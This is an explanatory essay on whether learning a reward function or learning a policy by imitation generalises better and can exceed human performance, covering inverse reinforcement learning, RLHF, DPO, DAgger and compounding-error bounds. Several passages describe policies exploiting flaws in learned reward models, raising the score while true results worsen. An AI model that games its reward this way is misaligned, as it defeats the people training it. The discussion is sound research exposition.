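# Learning a reward function or learning a policy: which generalises better, and which can exceed human performance

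## Rewards, policies and how each is learned from people

An artificial agent can learn a task from people by copying what they do, or by inferring what they are trying to achieve and then working out how to achieve it. An agent that copies learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. An agent that infers the aim learns a *reward function*, a rule that scores situations or actions by how good they are. It then needs *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that search for behaviour with a high total score. Engineers have trained robots and language models both ways. Researchers disagree about which approach produces behaviour that still works when the environment changes, and which can produce a system that outperforms the people it learned from.

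Learning from people matters because the reward function is often hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. It is much easier to show someone how to drive than to specify those weights.

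### A grid with one goal

In one example, an agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid in which one cell is the goal and some cells are walls. The *state* is the cell the agent occupies, and the *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. The *dynamics* are how the environment responds to actions. In this grid, a move into an open cell succeeds, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. Dynamics can also involve chance. In a larger grid Abbeel and Ng used in experiments, each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one.

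A policy for this grid assigns a move to every open cell. The reward function is much shorter. It gives 1 for the goal cell and 0 for all the others, and the run ends at the goal. This is the *true reward*, which expresses what the person wants. It is easy to state for the grid, but in most real tasks nobody has written it down, so a system has to use a *learned reward*, an estimate fitted to people's actions or judgments.

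The agent's aim is a high *return*, the total reward over time with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward of the cell that the agent occupies after t moves, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a case with γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps to reach the same goal gets 0.84. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route.

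A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. Under the best policy for the grid, a cell next to the goal has a value of 0.99, a cell two moves away 0.98, and a cell 15 moves away 0.86. *Regret* is how much less return a policy earns than the best policy, measured under the true reward. If an agent starts 15 moves from the goal, taking 17 moves gives a regret of about 0.02, while walking into a corner and staying there gives a regret of 0.86. Minimising regret is equivalent to maximising return, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out, but regret is zero when no other policy would do better.

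States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the sets of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness, a standard result that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates.

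### From a reward to a policy

When the dynamics are known and the states are few, a short calculation turns a reward function into a policy. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe one such method, value iteration. Adapted to the grid, it starts by giving the goal a value of 1 and every other cell a value of 0. Each sweep then replaces the value of every cell except the goal with that cell's own reward plus 0.99 times the highest value within one move of it. After one sweep, the goal's neighbours have a value of 0.99. After two, cells two moves away have a value of 0.98, and after fifteen, a starting cell fifteen moves away has a value of 0.86. Once the values stop changing, the best policy is to step to the neighbour with the highest value.

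Most real tasks have too many states for this, or dynamics that nobody knows. The agent then learns by acting, observing the rewards that follow, and shifting its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. Either way, the reward function is the only source of information about the goal. If someone mistakenly gives a corner cell a reward of 2, an agent that can reach it will usually go there.

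### Copying the demonstrator

Suppose a person steers the agent to the goal twenty times from different starting cells, and we record the move the person makes in each cell along the way. *Behavioural cloning* uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict these moves. The cell is the input and the move is the label, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the person's moves. The method uses no reward, and the agent does not need to try out any moves itself.

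The crudest way to copy a demonstrator is with a lookup table. Abbeel and Ng used one as a baseline that repeated the demonstrator's action in any state where one was recorded and acted at random everywhere else. A neural network can do better in states the demonstrator never visited, because it extends the pattern from similar states that the demonstrator did visit. Murphy notes that training still counts errors only in the states the demonstrator reached. Once the agent acts for itself, its own mistakes may take it to other states, where it can be wrong far more often.

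### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast behavioural cloning, which addresses how an expert performs a task, with methods that address why the expert behaves that way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave an early formal treatment of the second problem, which is to extract the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. Both the problem and the methods for solving it are called *inverse reinforcement learning*. An algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well on it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early success in helicopter flight. The method learned preferences over 24 features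 of the flight from recordings of an expert operator, and reinforcement learning on the resulting reward taught a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Demonstrations always fit more than one reward function. Twenty efficient walks to the goal fit a reward of 1 there, a reward of 5 there, or a reward of 1 there combined with a penalty on some cell that nobody entered. They even fit a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. An algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among reward functions. Ng and Russell's rule, as Jordan Alexander explains it in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), favours rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards, so that most states end up with none. A later rule, maximum entropy, assumes that the demonstrator takes a path with probability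 proportional to exp(total reward of the path), and picks the reward function that makes the recorded paths most likely. This allows for some human error, because poor paths are improbable but still possible.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without identifying the true reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The return of a policy is then w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of each feature's discounted total under the policy. If the agent's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return also lies within ε of the demonstrator's, for any weights of bounded size. Their algorithm searches for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights,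 adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls below ε. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the demonstrator on the true reward.

Arora and Doshi conclude that a learned reward should be graded by how much value the resulting policy loses under the true reward, which equals regret when the demonstrator is optimal. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is misleading because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, because one wrong move at the only gap in a wall can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

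### Learning the reward from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, but people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give, such as the movement of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns from such judgements. A person watched two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, while reinforcement learning trained the policy to score highly on the reward model. As the policy changed, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model learned from those comparisons too. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their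 time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

A comparison yields a choice and not a score, so the reward model needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r(A) is the total learned reward of clip A. Suppose clip A ends at the goal of the grid and scores 1, while clip B ends in a corner and scores 0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every clip's score would change no prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the person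 chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

### The same choice in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics just append that token to the text. Murphy classifies pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from the web, as behavioural cloning. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same method to chosen material. People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to predict them.

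The reward-based route is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a policy can overfit to the reward model and exploit its mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point: the average, over answers the current policy produces, of the logarithm of the current policy's probability for the answer divided by the starting policy's. Training then maximises

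average of r(x, y) − β × KL divergence of π from π₀

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the current policy and π₀ the starting one. The number β sets the price of moving.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Murphy derives it from the objective just given. For any reward r, the policy that maximises that objective is

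π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring answers. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels:

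P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

The right-hand side now contains only β and probabilities that language models can compute, so training can adjust the policy until the formula fits people's choices. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the formula predicts that people prefer A 80% of the time. DPO is therefore hard to classify as learning either a reward or a policy. It trains a policy directly, without reinforcement learning, but that policy also determines a reward function, up to an added constant for each prompt.

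Some rewards do not come from human judgement. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, and developers then use the result as the reward for reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

### Three views and four questions

Those who favour learning the reward argue that a goal can be described more compactly than the behaviour that achieves it, and that an agent with the goal can adapt to new surroundings and find better methods than its demonstrators used. Those who favour learning the policy argue that copying is simpler and more dependable, and that human data is better evidence of behaviour than of the reward behind it. Others focus on optimisation, which they argue magnifies any errors in a learned reward, so the score can rise while results get worse.

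Four questions divide them:

- Does a learned reward carry over to environments with different dynamics?
- Is a reward easier to learn than a policy, particularly in language models?
- What lets an agent outperform the people it learned from?
- How hard can an agent optimise a learned reward before the true return starts to fall?

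## The case for learning the reward

Ng and Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). The case for learning rewards still usually starts with that phrase. Abbeel and Ng used almost the same words in 2004 and described the idea as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) also list it as a presupposition, but leave out "robust". The three adjectives are separate claims, and a reward function could have one of these properties without the others.

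### Succinct, robust and transferable

A *succinct* definition is a short one. In the 10 by 10 grid, the reward function only has to specify the goal cell, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A policy written out as a table needs a move for each of the other 99 cells. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes up to 198 bits, and fewer if walls occupy some cells. The gap widens as the grid grows, and at 1,000 by 1,000 cells the goal takes about 20 bits and the table up to 2 million.

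Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator is a less artificial case. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm fitted a reward with 15 weights, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. The weights weren't guaranteed to be meaningful, but Abbeel and Ng found that they generally made intuitive sense. For the careful style, the weight was −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. When the driver hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. The learned controllers recognisably reproduced all five styles.

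A *robust* definition stays correct when events differ from the demonstrations. Suppose a random slip pushes the agent into a cell that the demonstrator never entered. A table copied from the demonstrations has no entry for that cell, but the goal is still the same, so an agent that knows the goal can plan a new route from there. Abbeel and Ng similarly argue that replaying a recorded highway drive would fail because the traffic is different every time. This is a stronger argument against replaying a path than against behavioural cloning, since a cloned policy can also react to the cars around it.

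A *transferable* definition can be used in another environment. The grid's columns are numbered from left to right and its rows from top to bottom. A wall fills column 6 except for a gap in row 2, and the goal is on the far side, in column 10 of row 2. The policy table sends the agent right to column 5, then along the wall to row 2 and through the gap. If someone blocks that gap and opens another in row 9, the reward function needs no correction, but the table's entries for column 5 are wrong in rows 2 to 9, and it has no entry for the new gap. Because of those eight wrong entries, the agent walks to the old gap from any of the 50 cells left of the wall and pushes against the block forever.

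The same holds if the agent's body changes. An agent that can also move diagonally could take shorter routes to the same goal, but the old table contains no diagonal moves. If the goal moves, the reward function is as wrong as the table, but correcting the reward function takes only another 6.6 bits.

According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to dynamics the learner has not seen. This holds only in principle because demonstrations in a single environment leave part of the reward undetermined. Gammelli and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning more generalisable than mimicking actions, but say only that "in certain cases" the reward reveals more about the task than a policy would.

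### What compactness is worth to a learner

To turn the 6.6-bit reward into a policy, the agent also needs a map of the walls and a *planner*, a program such as value iteration that works out the best moves. These three are enough to compute the table, so the shortest description of the policy is no longer than the reward, the map and the planner combined.

For one small grid, these extras outweigh the saving. A map takes up to 100 bits, one for each cell, and even a planner written in 100 characters of code takes 800 bits at 8 bits a character, while the plain table takes only 198 bits. The saving comes from reusing the map and planner for many goals. Fifty different goals on the same map would need fifty tables, or up to 9,900 bits, but one map, one planner and fifty goal cells take about 1,230. The reward saves even more if the agent already has a planner and can see the walls for itself.

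A short description also helps a learner only if the learner can represent it and tends to prefer it. The first condition depends on the learner's *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can represent, and the second on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others that fit the data equally well. A lookup table cannot exploit the fact that all its moves lead to one cell. A neural network trained to copy moves might learn to encode the goal and a search procedure, and if it could also see the walls, it could still find a route when one moved. Conversely, a reward learner that fits an unrestricted number to every cell gains nothing from the simplicity of the true reward. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards biases the learner towards simple reward functions by leaving most cells with no reward.

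Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments show how much the right bias can help. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, the same in all its cells, so the reward learner had only 64 weights to fit. They compared the reward learner with the lookup table and with two policies that followed a single rule throughout each region. One chose each move as often as the demonstrator had in that region, and the other always took the demonstrator's most common move there.

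The reward learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recorded runs, far fewer than the copying methods needed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried rewards. The policies that used one rule for each region beat the lookup table at first, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because those rules were too crude.

The comparison favoured the reward learner, though, because it had the exact dynamics, an exact planner and features that could express the true reward, while the copying methods had no dynamics or planner. The result is good evidence that learning a compact reward takes fewer demonstrations when the dynamics, planner and features are supplied. It is much weaker evidence about a learner that has to discover the dynamics and features itself.

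Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the features in the same way. With k features, it is enough to record m runs, where

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in return and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The bound does not depend on the number of cells, so a grid of a million cells would need no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features. The guarantee is very conservative. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations.

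The dynamics matter even before the planning starts. Ng and Russell proved an exact condition for a policy to be the best one under a reward, which The Gradient restates. Label the policy's chosen move in every state as action 1. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Because the condition includes P₁ and Pₐ, using it to infer a reward requires knowing or estimating how the environment responds to actions.

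All this takes computation. Each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, and they ran 30 rounds for each driving style. When the environment changes, the agent can keep its goal but has to plan its behaviour again. In the grid with the moved gap, this takes 24 sweeps of value iteration, or fewer than 9,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A robot that does not know its new dynamics may need a long period of fresh training, with the falls and collisions that involves.

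### Separating the goal from the method

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) made a broader case for learned rewards in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed that a reward model should learn from a user's feedback *what* to achieve, while an agent learns *how* to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The two would train at the same time, as in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment.

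The proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most humans can work out what others want, and that machine learning can already handle concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledge that current models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs altered to fool them, but they do not think this contradicts the assumption. This weakness does limit how much the cat-and-dog example proves, because a reward model faces a harder test than a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Leike and colleagues say this may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

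Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. One of their examples is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponential time with known algorithms, but a proposed route is quick to check. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct is about as hard as answering the question. For these, they say, the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. Researchers disagree about how much easier judging is than producing for language models, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*.

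If judging is easier, the user can leave the agent to solve the *credit assignment problem*, which is to work out which earlier actions caused an outcome. After a game of Go, it is easy to see who won but hard to tell which moves were responsible. A demonstrator needs to have largely solved this problem already, because a demonstration is only useful if its moves are good. Someone who scores outcomes does not, because the agent can try many moves and find out which ones lead to high scores. For this reason, Leike and colleagues expect that following demonstrations will not usually produce strongly superhuman performance.

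This is at least as much an argument for learning from judgements rather than demonstrations as it is for learning a reward rather than a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning also produces a reward, but it normally needs a demonstrator who already performs fairly well. Ranking imperfect demonstrations can loosen that requirement. The prospect of exceeding human performance therefore depends less on having a reward function than on the source of the information used to learn it.

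Leike and colleagues list some practical advantages of keeping the reward separate from the policy. The user does not have to comment on every action, which would be infeasible for an agent that needs weeks of real-time play to learn an Atari game. Engineers can keep the reward model and switch to a better learning algorithm when one appears. They can also trace faults more easily. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, they can check whether the reward model gave breaking it a high score, or gave it a low score and the policy failed to avoid the accident. The second kind of fault can occur even with a perfect reward, because the agent may explore too little or stop improving too soon.

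A separate reward model also has to be reliable. Both the policy and the reward model can fail on inputs that differ from the training data, and Leike and colleagues regard the reward model's failure as more serious. If the reward model still works, further training can sometimes repair the policy, but an agent trained on a broken reward model will learn the wrong thing.

Leike and colleagues give a simple proof that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The proof uses the set of all acceptable histories, meaning complete records of what the agent did and observed, and rewards the agent only while its history is in that set. Any policy that is optimal for this reward behaves acceptably. But such a reward is just a list of the permitted behaviour and may be no shorter than a policy, so the proof shows that rewards can express what people want, but not that they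 can do so succinctly. Leike and colleagues accept that a real reward model would also have to learn the function from a reasonable amount of data.

Some outcomes are too complicated for a person to judge unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues suggest *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next agent. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, a user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user also trains these assistants with reward models, on tasks that are easier to judge than the novel. The assistants have to cover everything that matters, because the writing agent could make arbitrary choices about any aspect they neglect. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes grow or shrink as it helps train the next.

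### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching form of reward learning, in which an AI system would learn a *utility function* that captures what humans care about in general. A utility function works like a reward function but can score entire histories. If the system pursued this function more capably than people could, it would make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

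Shah treats this as a way to define good behaviour and leaves aside whether anyone could build it. He assumes unlimited computing power and data, including records of how a person would act in any simulated environment if given false memories to match it. These assumptions remove some serious practical problems, such as the risk that a real system acts on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or enters situations where the function no longer holds. One reader objected that even the idealised version has a problem, because a person with different memories might have different values. Shah agreed that if so, the project of finding someone's true utility function is in doubt.

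To do better than people, the system must also separate their aims from their mistakes. A demonstrator who always walks around one open cell in the grid may dislike that cell or may wrongly believe it is a wall. The moves are the same either way, but a better agent should avoid the cell if the demonstrator dislikes it and walk through it if the demonstrator is mistaken. In the discussion under his essay, Shah says ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

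*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as one of the techniques that people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use for AI alignment. The most naive plan was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise that reward. People knew at the time that this plan had many problems. More careful versions had the person and the robot act together, with the robot uncertain about what the person wanted, but these proved too hard to apply to large models. By 2022 the default was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is much closer to what Leike and colleagues proposed.

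Shah contrasts the ambitious goal with *narrow value learning*, which aims for behaviour that people want in a limited domain and does not expect it to extend to novel circumstances. Copying a person and learning from comparisons both count as narrow, although learning from comparisons can produce superhuman performance. Shah also puts most inverse reinforcement learning in this category, because the early algorithms try to match the demonstrator and even the few meant for new conditions are designed to handle only fairly small changes. He thinks the method improves on imitation mainly by offering the hope of a good inductive bias, which would let the system learn from fewer demonstrations and generalise a little further.

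That claim is much more modest than Ng and Russell's, and it fits Abbeel and Ng's grid results better. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets Abbeel and Ng's algorithm similarly. It treats the learned reward as a classifier for recognising the demonstrator, and reinforcement learning as a search for a policy that the classifier misidentifies as the demonstrator.

A commenter replied to Shah that learning a reward can do more than supply a better bias. Suppose a human does X half the time and Y half the time, and the learner can predict the details of X but not of Y. For instance, a person crosses a stream by a bridge on half of the trips and by jumping between stepping stones on the others. A robot can reproduce the walk across the bridge but not the jumps. Behavioural cloning trains it to predict which way the person goes. If it gives the bridge a probability of p, its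 average penalty is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when p is one half. A robot that chose the bridge 99% of the time would have a penalty of 2.31, so training moves it back towards an even split. The cloned robot therefore heads for the stones on half its trips and falls in. If crossing is worth 1 and falling in is worth 0, it averages 0.5. A robot that infers from the same trips that the person wants to reach the far bank can take the bridge every time and average 1.

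More demonstrations would not close this gap, because the cloned robot has already learned how often the person uses the stones but cannot reproduce the jumps. If it could, both robots would cross every time.

The advantage also depends on which features the reward can use. If they include the route as well as the arrival, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would find that a robot that always takes the bridge uses it more often than the person does. In its next round it would reward time spent on the stones, and the robot would end up in the water again. To keep the robot on the bridge, the reward must depend on reaching the far bank and not on the route.

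## The case for learning the policy directly

Copying can fail badly, as it did for the robot at the stream, but its defenders claim three advantages. The learner needs no theory of how behaviour reveals goals, it does not exploit flaws in a reward function, and it can become more capable than any of the people it copied.

To infer a reward, a learner has to assume something about how people's aims lead to their actions, for example that they always act optimally. If the assumption is wrong, the reward can be wrong too. If the demonstrator who avoids an open cell has mistaken it for a wall, a reward learner that assumes optimal behaviour will wrongly infer that the cell has a low reward. A cloned policy copies the mistake, which adds a step or two to its path, but it involves no mistaken reward that could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

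Cloning also avoids the thousands or millions of steps in the environment that reinforcement learning often takes, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note. If the demonstrator is a slow planning program, the trained network can replace it and run in a fixed time, and can sometimes handle larger problems than the program could.

Behavioural cloning is also a kind of optimisation, but it optimises agreement with recorded actions, so the policy that scores best is one that acts as the demonstrator does. A learned reward can be highest at a point where it is wrong. In the grid, one mistaken reward can lead the agent to the wrong cell on nearly every run. If 1 in 100 of the recorded moves is wrong instead, a policy that copies them faithfully makes a wrong move about 1% of the time.

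### How small errors compound

Even a low error rate can do a lot of damage, because each action affects which states come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out this classic objection to cloning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The learner disagrees with the demonstrator with probability e, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as e × T².

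With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 10. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error on the first step and none afterwards. That error may take the agent somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has learned nothing and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every step. The expected extra loss is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the expected extra loss falls to about 4.9, because a later mistake affects fewer steps. If the agent recovered from each mistake at once and lost only 1, the total would be e × T, or 0.1.

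Ross and colleagues' remedy is to correct the learner in the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), begins with ordinary cloning. The learner then acts, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for every state the learner visits. The algorithm adds these examples to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most u × e × T, plus a constant that does not grow with T. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is the 0.1 above, ignoring the constant. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as high as 100, and the guarantee is no better than cloning's. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its e is the error on the learner's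 own states, which may be more varied and harder to learn.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from the screen image. With plain cloning, more laps of data didn't help, because the laps were all similar and none showed a recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration began from that position, but the Mario trained with DAgger learned to get free.

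The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner read each word letter by letter and used its prediction for the previous letter to help identify the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong prediction changes only a small part of the learner's next input, so errors are less likely to compound.

### When the objection holds

The T² bound treats e as fixed while the run gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more evidence about the policy, so e may fall. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this can remove the extra factor of T. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same −log p penalty that developers use to train language models. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, the loss of return is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

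8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner can represent and n is the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on the length of the run only through R, which may grow with it. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss below a tenth of R, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, the learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so training that makes disagreement rare on the demonstrator's runs also makes it rare on the learner's. Suppose this chance is 10% for runs of either 100 or 1,000 steps. Then e is about 0.001 for the shorter run and 0.0001 for the longer one. The worst-case bound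 e × T² rises from 10 to 100, in proportion to the length of the run.

This result holds only if the learner uses the same policy, or at least the same parameters, at every step; otherwise N grows with the length of the run. The learner must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, or the performance lost to the mismatch may again grow with T². If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations required can also grow with T², and corrections like DAgger's do not help in general then.

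In Foster and colleagues' experiments, regret did not rise significantly with run length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did rise in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the demonstrator's policy also became more complex with length. Each learner had the same network design as its demonstrator, which guaranteed that it could represent the demonstrator's policy, but nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is human.

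*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning got markedly worse over longer runs when the learner could not represent the demonstrator's policy, and suggests that this mismatch matters more than a shortage of demonstrations. The earlier game results fit that explanation, because Ross and colleagues used linear models that were given only screen features, while the demonstrator in Mario had access to the game's internal state.

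The objection applies again, and more strongly, when actions are continuous. A learner can match a choice among four moves exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the system naturally damps disturbances. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. The corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrator well will fail on one of the two systems.

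This is a worst case, and it did not occur with Foster and colleagues' walker, which also has continuous actions. Nor does it favour learning a reward instead, because the proof also covers inverse reinforcement learning unless the agent can interact further with the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning can avoid the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. They also found that more complex policies helped in simulation, including *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

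*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies how much chunking can limit the growth of errors. For a policy that sees only the current state, the error can grow by a factor of about 2^T over T steps. With chunks of k actions that the learner fits well, the factor is at most about (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 40 steps, the error can grow by a factor of about a trillion without chunks, but at most about 59,000 with chunks of eight. A policy that reacts to an old observation gets the same reduction without chunks, so the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states.

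Another option is to round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the rounding error remains no matter how many demonstrations are used, and that its effect can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

Language models are closer to the favourable case because their actions are discrete tokens, they are trained with the logarithmic loss, and they apply the same parameters at every step. But the strongest guarantee does not cover language models, because human writers can continue the same text in different ways and no network represents those writers exactly.

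### How a copy can outperform its sources

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation learning is not generally meant to outperform the expert. But it sometimes does when it learns from many experts. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) describes five ways this could happen.

The simplest way for a learned policy to outperform the people it imitates is to average out their *noise*. Suppose 25 people estimate the height of a tower, and their errors are independent with a typical size of 10 metres. The typical error of their average is 10/√25, or 2 metres, so a model that has learned to give the average answer beats most of the people it learned from. If all 25 people also tend to guess 5 metres too high, averaging doesn't remove that shared bias, and the typical error of the average rises to 5.4 metres.

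*Specialisation* helps because people tend to write about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor with the reverse record. Each scores 70% on an even mix of the two. If lawyers write 90% of the legal answers in the training data and doctors write 90% of the medical ones, a model that simply imitates those answers scores 86% on the same mix. If the proportions were reversed, so that people mostly wrote outside their own fields, it would score 54%. Cunningham mentions astrology as a subject where the people who write most may know least.

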